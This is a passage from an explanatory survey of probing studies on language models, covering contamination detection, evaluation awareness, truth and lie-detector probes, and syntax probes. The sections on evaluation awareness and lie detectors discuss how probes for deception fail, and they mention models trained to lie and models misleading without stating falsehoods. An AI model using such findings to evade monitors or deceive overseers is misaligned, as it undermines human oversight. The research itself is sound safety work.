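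Braun requires that nobody could use the text alone to tell the two sets apart. WikiMIA, a common test set, fails this requirement because its seen and unseen texts come from different periods. A classifier with no access to the model under test told them apart with about 86% accuracy. On two parts of the Pile, a training corpus with its own held-out portion, the same method scored 49% to 52%, so those sets are suitable.

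When the match is imperfect, researchers can subtract the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's. Braun calls this difference excess separability and tested it on simulated data with no contamination. A test based on the largest excess across the layers wrongly reported contamination in 3% of runs with 96 surface features and in 99% with 1,200.

Adding features to the baseline, a surface classifier, lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57% because it had to learn more weights from the same number of examples. The probe's lead grew as a result, even though the texts differed no more than before. A researcher should therefore choose the surface classifier that predicts best on held-out data, which may not be the one with the most features.

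Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If A_ℓ is its accuracy at layer ℓ, B is the surface classifier's accuracy, and the weights w_ℓ add up to zero, then

the sum of w_ℓ(A_ℓ − B) = the sum of w_ℓA_ℓ

and B drops out. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read in deeper layers, so Braun estimates that pattern by splitting the reference questions into two groups and subtracts it.

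This correction adds its own noise. In models whose developers had deliberately included test questions in the training data, one comparison gave p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction. The method detected no contamination, even in a model whose training data repeated the questions 50 times.

### Crossing format and purpose

If each class appears in each format, format alone can't predict the class. Devbunova used such a crossed design to test probes for evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) took the usual approach of drawing evaluation prompts from benchmarks and deployment prompts from real user requests, and its probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also worked on other datasets. But success on a new dataset is weak evidence that a probe reads more than format if the evaluation prompts still look like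 benchmark questions and the deployment prompts still look like chat.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used four sets of prompts to separate purpose from format. In one set, another language model had rewritten user requests as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained two probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user requests, and the other on all four sets. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

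| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual training | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten user requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe's classifications matched the format almost perfectly. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as evaluation and none of the dialogue lines. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the original benchmark questions and user requests, so length doesn't explain the result. Rewriting the user requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

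Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation. The evidence for that is weaker, because the probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sets. If each set forms its own cluster of representations, Cover's count implies that a linear probe can learn which clusters to label as evaluation, even if those clusters have nothing else in common.

The dialogue lines make this explanation more likely. They are the first turns of conversations, and little about them suggests a test, yet the probe classified every one as evaluation. It classified none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, both standard safety benchmarks, that way. Real users make harmful requests too, so the model may not represent those prompts as tests, but there is even less reason to expect it to represent an ordinary line of dialogue as one.

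A stricter test would train a probe on the two sets in benchmark format and score it on the two in casual format. A probe that had only learned to recognise its training sets would be unlikely to succeed. It would be better still to use several sources for each combination of purpose and format, and to test on sources left out of training.

Matched training prompts help only if the test data are also well designed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the probes could separate real conversations from honesty benchmark questions. In all six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. They concluded from a control with random probes that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness, but this control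 can't rule out that the probe's direction also tracks the difference between chat and benchmark questions.

The wording of the training prompts also matters. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs without changing the task. Noël then scored the probe direction from each pair on four sizes of Qwen2.5. The correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had found opposite trends in how the score changes with model size, and Noël could reproduce either one by changing the wording.

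Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would need about nine such pairs, even if the models differ as much as published scores imply. Adding test questions would hardly help, because the ranking of the models changes with the wording.

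## Did probes for truth find truth?

Confounds are especially hard to avoid in probes for truth because researchers can only label a statement if they know whether it is true. The true statements they pick are usually widely believed, easy to look up and common in the text that language models learn from, and a probe could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. No labels exist for the cases where people most want a truth probe, such as when a model produces a falsehood that nobody can check.

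### A probe that never sees a label

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on a logical property of truth, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Write out each yes–no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
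2. Run both versions through the language model and store the representation of the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" representation from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" representation from every "No" version. This is the normalisation step.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the sum of two losses:

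consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The final answer is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The losses don't determine which side of the boundary means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both options and kept the better one, so the accuracy can't fall below 50%.

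Normalisation is included because the two versions are easiest to tell apart by their last word. Subtracting each group's mean makes the probe's weighted sums average to zero over the "Yes" versions and also over the "No" versions, so the average score before conversion to a probability is the bias, b, for both groups. A linear probe can't give every "Yes" version a positive score and every "No" version a negative one, because b would have to be both positive and negative.

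Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. Across the five models that remained after excluding one trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted so that half were "Yes") and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. Most of the gain over the models' own answers came from T5, which improved by 12.7 points. The other four models improved by an average of less than 2 points.

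A second result attracted more interest. When the prompt began with questions answered wrongly, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to find correct answers in the model's representations even when its output was wrong. Such prompts did not cause a similar drop in most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model.

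Because CCS used no labels, it also seemed to avoid the problem of a probe learning the task from its labels. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth were likely to satisfy the same consistency properties.

### Any yes–no feature satisfies the loss

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels, using two conditions: the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" for a question must sum to one, and it must be confident in one of them. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes–no feature of the questions satisfies these conditions. Suppose someone adds a random word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of each question. A probe that gives the correct answers satisfies both conditions, but so does one that answers "Yes" whenever the word is "banana" and "No" whenever it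 is "shed".

| Question | Correct answer | Added word | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Banana probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 5? | No | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is ice hot? | No | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, both probes give probabilities that add up to 1, and the smaller one is 0. Both losses are therefore zero for both probes, although the banana probe gets only half the questions right. Setting p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f makes both losses zero for any feature f that is 1 or 0 for each question.

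Imperfect probes have the same problem. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. Swapping the two probabilities leaves both losses unchanged, but the averaged probability of "Yes" drops from 0.85 to 0.15. Making this swap on any subset of the questions reverses the probe's answers to them without changing either loss.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute f, or that training will find it, but Cover's count suggests that a linear probe can often compute f. With 1,000 questions, there are 2,000 vectors, two per question, each with 4,096 entries. If they are in general position apart from the effect of centring, a linear probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any set of answers except all "Yes" or all "No". The answers it ends up with depend on what stands out most in the representations.

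Farquhar and colleagues tested this by training CCS probes on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The probes differed only in their random starting weights and were supposed to detect whether a review was positive. When the researchers added "banana" or "shed" to each prompt at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes predicted the added word perfectly.

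In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and nearly half the probes learned her opinion on the questions those views applied to.

On a more charitable reading of the result with Alice, CCS may have found which ending fits the text. The prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", and in a story where everyone copies Alice, the speaker would too. Finding the ending that fits would still be a failure for a method meant to find what the model knows, and a user without labels couldn't detect it.

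The logical constraint may not have contributed much. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that a much simpler method, taking the direction in which the paired representations differ most, is 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies an implicit assumption in CCS that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after normalisation removes the one between "Yes" and "No". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) still use CCS in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applying it to harmful and harmless statements and interpreting its scores as the model's beliefs. They find that replacing "not" with a meaningless string lowers the scores of some models, which shows sensitivity to negation but can't show whether the probe detects belief or something else, such as social acceptability.

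### The word "not"

Training probes with labels doesn't solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained MLP probes on LLaMA-30B's representations of true and false statements about several topics, and tested them on a topic left out of training. They then inserted "not" into the test statements, which reverses their truth values. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three of the model's 60 layers.

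| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | none | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Science, negated | none | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, negated | about companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | none | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | none | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies, negated | about science | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

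These figures overstate how well the probes did, because Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes each time. In the rows with negated training statements, the probes had also trained on the un-negated versions of the test statements.

Scores below 50% are informative because a probe that detected nothing relevant would be right half the time. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same answer as the original, so it would get about 18% of the negated science statements right. The actual scores lie between these two levels. The probes had learned something that correlates with truth in plain statements, but this correlation partly reverses in negated ones.

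CCS did no better. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so it had learned to detect negation. Normalisation should have made this harder, but the argument about averages only holds for linear probes, and these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of logical coherence would be enough to show that a probe has found truth. If "true" obeys the laws of probability, so does "true and commonly believed", because the probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1.

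### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replied with simpler statements and more careful tests. Their datasets cover cities, Spanish words and number comparisons, and include negated or reversed versions of the statements. They suggested that earlier probes had read something like "close association". Such a probe would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" true, because Paris and France are closely associated. Training on both versions prevents a probe from using association to tell true statements from false ones.

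In the larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their reversals classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so any confound that applied to both would have to be quite abstract.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting how likely a statement was as text. Truth correlated with log probability at 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 for the negated versions, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like the negated one, so likelihood alone can't explain the success of the truth probes.

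Their interventions are weaker evidence on this point. They shifted the representations of false Spanish translations along a probe's direction and measured how far Llama-2-13B moved towards calling them true. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is for true statements. A direction taken from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85, but one from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on those translations, so the test could hardly separate the two.

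Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a more exact explanation of the trouble with "not". They model the representation of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p, the polarity, is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

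The difference between the average true and average false statement is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained on plain statements, by taking the difference of the averages, uses the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negated statements. If they have the same length, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it gets the answers backwards.

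Bürger and colleagues fitted the model to the 12th layer of LLaMA3-8B and built a classifier from t_G and a separate direction for polarity. They compared it with an ordinary linear probe and CCS. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | New topics | Statements with "and" or "or" | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and polarity | 93.9 | 75.1 | 95 |
| Linear probe | 94.5 | 70.2 | 79 |
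| CCS | 82.3 | 69.7 | 73 |

The role-play test used 104 replies that were clearly truthful or clearly lies, from scenarios such as an estate agent who has a reason to hide a termite problem. On new topics the linear probe did just as well, because it too had trained on negated statements. CCS did far better than in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, so their near-chance results depended partly on the set-up.

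### The two directions change with depth

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G accounted for a larger share than t_P.

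This fits the formula well. Probes trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 classified negated statements almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but this stopped in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence across layers in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were first opposite, then perpendicular, then aligned.

The two-direction picture therefore describes only one stage of processing. It also may not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they used late layers, where t_G should dominate. However, they probed a different model, used more varied statements, and read activations at the last word instead of the full stop.

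Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder. A probe trained on two-city statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. So the activations for the longer lists did carry information about truth, but in a different direction. With arithmetic, probes could read truth for statements with one operation, but probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. This result is harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could do the arithmetic. If it couldn't, it would have no representation of whether the equation was correct for a probe to find.

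The direction a probe finds also depends on wording. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) finds that truth directions are sensitive to context, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in how a statement is presented make truth harder to read across probing methods, models and datasets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and cautions that the probes may be measuring something other than truth.

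*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the successes with the failures by proposing that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions. A probe may then transfer widely or fail badly, depending on the domains. The domain-specific directions were better at changing the model's behaviour. One explanation the paper offers is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the general direction would exist mainly in the probe's weights, like the map that a probe can assemble from separate country features.

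### Probes for lies

A lie detector has to separate what the model says from what it represents as true, which creates more opportunities for confounds. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history had a perfect AUC on geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt beginning "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the prompt template.

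von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests to expose such shortcuts. They had language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would normally say, even if the character believes it. In one version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the other, true and false answers both follow the character's prompt.

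Three further tests set truth against a rival:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer is the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" for 7 + 6.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for five probes based on earlier work and one new one.

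| What the probe trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
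| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New: facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The five earlier probes look about equally good with separate prompts, but two of them fall below chance with the same prompt. All five fall below chance on the compliance test, where the probe that scores 0.032 ranks the false answer in the right brackets above the true answer in the wrong brackets about 97% of the time.

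The new probe's perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, because its training data pitted truth against obedience. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since it wasn't trained on any characters. Still, passing these tests doesn't rule out other shortcuts. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the characters. In other work on monitoring, lie detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models only told to lie.

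Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some language models can reliably mislead without stating anything false.

### What a "truth direction" could still be

There is good evidence for a truth direction for short, uncontroversial factual statements. In several models, a linear probe trained on both plain and negated statements can separate true from false on topics it has not seen. Nobody has shown that one direction works for every kind of statement, prompt and layer, and the results on counting are evidence against that.

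Among the alternative explanations of what truth probes detect, text likelihood has the most evidence against it, at least for probes trained on plain and negated facts. These probes work even where likely text is false, both on Marks and Tegmark's negated statements and in the test by von Klinski and colleagues. Other lie detectors seem to rely on likelihood.

A probe may also read what the surrounding text presents as true. CCS did this with Alice's opinion, and some lie detectors seem to do it with characters. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the probe is for. A model continuing a flat-earther's speech has to keep track of what a flat-earther would say, so a probe that reads this has found something real, though not what the model would say in its own role.

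The hardest possibility to exclude is that a truth probe detects agreement with what the assistant would say or with what most people believe. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that a probe can distinguish truth from obedience if its training data separate the two. But they discarded every question that the assistant normally got wrong, so in their data "true" and "what the assistant would say" are the same label. Marks and Tegmark likewise acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish truth from common belief. Separating these would require true statements that most people and most texts deny but that the model could still work out. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection applies fully here, because researchers are least able to label such statements.

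## Did probes show that language models build parse trees?

Grammar probes avoid the labelling problem that truth probes have. Linguists' annotations of the Penn Treebank provide dependency trees, which link words to the words they depend on, so researchers can check a probe's output link by link.

These links often skip over other words. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" comes right before "was", but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was", while "store" is four steps away, through "to", "ran" and "chef". Tracking such links would help a language model predict the next sentence. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether the vectors of ELMo and BERT contain whole trees of this kind.

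### Turning a tree into distances

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. Anyone who knows all the distances in a sentence also knows the tree, because the linked words are the ones at distance 1. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for the distances. Since vectors hold much besides grammar, their structural probe first multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, B, and then takes the squared distance:

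d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here h_i and h_j are the representations of words i and j. The same B serves for every sentence, and its entries are the probe's only adjustable numbers. For a sentence of n words, the training loss is

(1/n²) × the sum over all pairs i, j of |d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²|

where d_T is the distance in the annotated tree. Dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating the total.

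Take the sentence "Dogs chase small cats". "Dogs" and "cats" attach to "chase", and "small" attaches to "cats". A perfect B could send the words to these points:

- chase: (0, 0, 0)
- dogs: (1, 0, 0)
- cats: (0, 1, 0)
- small: (0, 1, 1)

"Dogs" and "small" differ by 1 in all three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, the same as the number of steps between them in the tree. The other pairs match too, because each link has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so squared lengths add up along a path. This works for any tree with enough dimensions.

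Ordinary distance can't do the same. Suppose a word has three neighbours in the tree, each at distance 1 from it and therefore 2 from each other. Any two of them must lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which leaves no place for the third. This may be why Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better in practice.

Real predictions are inexact. The last column of this table contains made-up examples.

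| Pair | Steps in the tree | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 1.2 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 1.3 |
| small, cats | 1 | 0.8 |
| chase, small | 2 | 1.7 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 1.9 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 2.6 |

Hewitt and Manning read off a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to start from any word and repeatedly add the unconnected word that is closest to any connected one. Starting from "dogs", this adds "chase" (1.2 from "dogs"), then "cats" (1.3 from "chase"), then "small" (0.8 from "cats"), and all three links are correct.

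If the prediction for "chase" and "cats" had been 1.8, "small" would have joined the tree first, linked to "chase", and "cats" would then have joined, linked to "small". That tree just links each word to the next, yet two of its three links are correct.

The spanning tree doesn't show which word in a link is the parent. To find the parent, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to make the squared length ‖Bh_i‖² match word i's depth in the parse tree. The word with the smallest squared length is the predicted root.

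### What the structural probe found

The main score is the percentage of links that the predicted tree gets right, ignoring their direction. The second column gives the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, and the third shows how often the depth probe found the root. The first four rows are baselines.

| Representation | Correct links, % | Distance correlation | Correct root, % |
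|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of layer 0 vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

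The probe compares two vectors at a time, so anything it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. Hewitt and Liang showed that a related bilinear probe can memorise random attachments, but memorising words can't explain these scores, because ELMo's layer 0 identifies the words and the probe does worse on that layer than the word-chain baseline.

The untrained layer is the closest comparison for ELMo's layer 1, which scores 17 points higher with training. Hewitt and Manning found that most of the trees from the untrained layer were small variations on the word chain. They didn't test an untrained BERT, so the source of BERT's larger lead is less certain. Word identity matters more for finding roots. Layer 0 gets more than half of them right, presumably because some words, mostly verbs, are often roots.

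Restricting B to 64 or 128 rows barely reduced accuracy, although BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 entries. The information the probe uses therefore takes up a small part of the vector space.

Hewitt and Manning conclude that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". "Entire" is too strong, because with 82.5% of links correct, about three of the 19 links in a 20-word sentence are wrong. If errors were independent, only about 3% of such sentences would get a completely correct tree. Errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but the result is better described as a strong correlation between vector distance and tree distance. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds that squared distances are designed to represent whether a link exists, but not its type or direction.

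### Replacing the words with invented ones

A probe could also link words by their meaning. It might connect "eat" and "food" because their vectors encode that the two words are related, without any information about the grammar of the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

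Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took test sentences from an English treebank and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words in the same grammatical form. "The dogs chase a small cat" might become "The blens trome a drulk fleen". A reader can still tell who does what to whom, and each new sentence keeps the parse tree of the original. They trained their probes on 9,444 normal sentences and tested them on both versions of the test set. A probe that relied only on grammar should score the same on both.

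They applied the structural probe and a perceptron probe to the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The perceptron probe computes the same kind of distance as the structural probe but is trained only to make the spanning tree correct. They scored the perceptron probe by correct links and the structural probe by distance correlation.

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. All three still beat the baselines, BERT by 20.4 points.

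For the structural probe, the baseline gives all sentences of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

These percentages make the drop look larger than it was. The correlations fell by only 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa. The baseline ignores the words, so its score is the same on both test sets, and the models' leads over it were small to begin with because word order and sentence length predict much of the tree.

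Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, and they make no claim about how much syntax the models encode. Their caution is justified, because at least two other things could have lowered the scores.

The correct tree sometimes depends on meaning. In "She eats pasta with a fork", "with a fork" describes the eating, while in "She eats pasta with cheese", "with cheese" describes the pasta. Nobody could choose between these trees for the nonsense version, "She tromes plisk with a drunt", but the test counts only the original sentence's tree as correct, so even a perfect parser would lose points.

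The other is how the experiment handles word pieces. Tokenisers usually cut unfamiliar words into several tokens. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first token's vector, whereas Hewitt and Manning had averaged the vectors of all a word's pieces. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for the first piece of an invented word can't reflect an ending such as "-s" or "-ing" in a later piece. These endings are among the main grammatical clues left in the sentence. BERT reads in both directions, so its first-piece vector can reflect them, which may partly explain why GPT-2 did worst.

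Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, ran a similar test with grammatical nonsense in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. Probe scores fell again, but the probes kept most of their performance, which Arps and colleagues take as evidence that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning. Both studies found that probes lost some performance but kept much of it, and they differ mainly in whether they emphasise the loss or what remained. Neither result supports the view that probes rely only on grammar or only on meaning.

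Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also point out how simple the probed trees are. Five words have 5³ = 125 possible trees if links have no direction or type. With directions and the 36 link types of their treebank, there are

5 × 5³ × 36⁴ ≈ 1.05 billion.

Some of the 125 trees are much more common than others, which makes the right tree easier to guess. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether structural probes find abstract syntax or rely on other factors. It examines the distance between words in the sentence, their depth in the tree and the probability the model gives them.

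### Does BERT process language in stages?

Older language software usually worked in stages, analyzing grammar before meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow the same sequence: parts of speech, parsing, named entities (such as people and places), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

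Their evidence included a statistic called the expected layer. For each layer ℓ, they trained a probe that could use every layer up to ℓ, and recorded how much its score improved on the probe that stopped one layer earlier. With Δ_ℓ for this gain, the expected layer in a 12-layer model is

(1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + … + 12 × Δ₁₂) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₂).

Suppose a probe scores 60% on layer 0, then 80%, 85% and 90% as it gets layers 1, 2 and 3, with no gain after that. The gains are 20, 5 and 5 points, so the expected layer is (20 + 10 + 15)/30 = 1.5. Now suppose the probe for another task starts at 90% and gains 6 points, all at layer 3. Its expected layer is 3, because the statistic describes only the improvement over layer 0. The second task therefore seems to happen later, even though its probe already scores 90% on layer 0.

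The layer at which a task seems to be processed also depends on which examples are in the dataset. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings of Tenney and colleagues but disputed the interpretation. They measured each example's context length, the distance between the first and last tokens involved in the prediction. For dependencies, coreference and two other tasks, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts. A task can therefore seem to come late because its dataset has many long examples.

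This can even reverse the order of two tasks, as in the following made-up case. It assumes the total gain is the same for short and long examples, so the overall expected layer is a simple weighted average.

| Task | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of long examples | Expected layer, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 90% | 4.7 |
| Named entities | 3 | 6 | 10% | 3.3 |

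Dependencies come first at both lengths but second overall. Slobodkin and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. Dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range of lengths, but the order flipped in an artificial dataset where all the dependencies spanned nine or more tokens and all the named entities spanned three to five. With length held constant, parsing comes before named entities, as Tenney and colleagues said.

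Other parts of the sequence are less secure. When Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks in a pair the same distribution of lengths, the gap between the tasks' expected layers became more than 50 times larger in one pair, a change of 1.24 layers. The original gap must have been less than about 0.03 layers, which is too small to support any claim about order. In another pair the gap shrank by 86%, and in some pairs the two tasks switched order.

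Varying the lengths for each task separately could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. That is a small share of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the tasks still constrain the order considerably, but a single dataset is not enough to determine BERT's order of processing.

A fixed order wouldn't prove that BERT has a pipeline either. In a pipeline, each stage uses the output of earlier ones, but the expected layer shows only where a probe's score improves. Coreference could become readable after parsing without depending on it. *Derivational Probing* (2025) still uses the expected layer, combining it with structural probes to study how trees develop across layers.

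### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If language models rely on the trees that probes read, models with more accurate trees might also make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this on 32 open models with up to eight billion parameters in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). The researchers included Manning, who had helped invent the structural probe.

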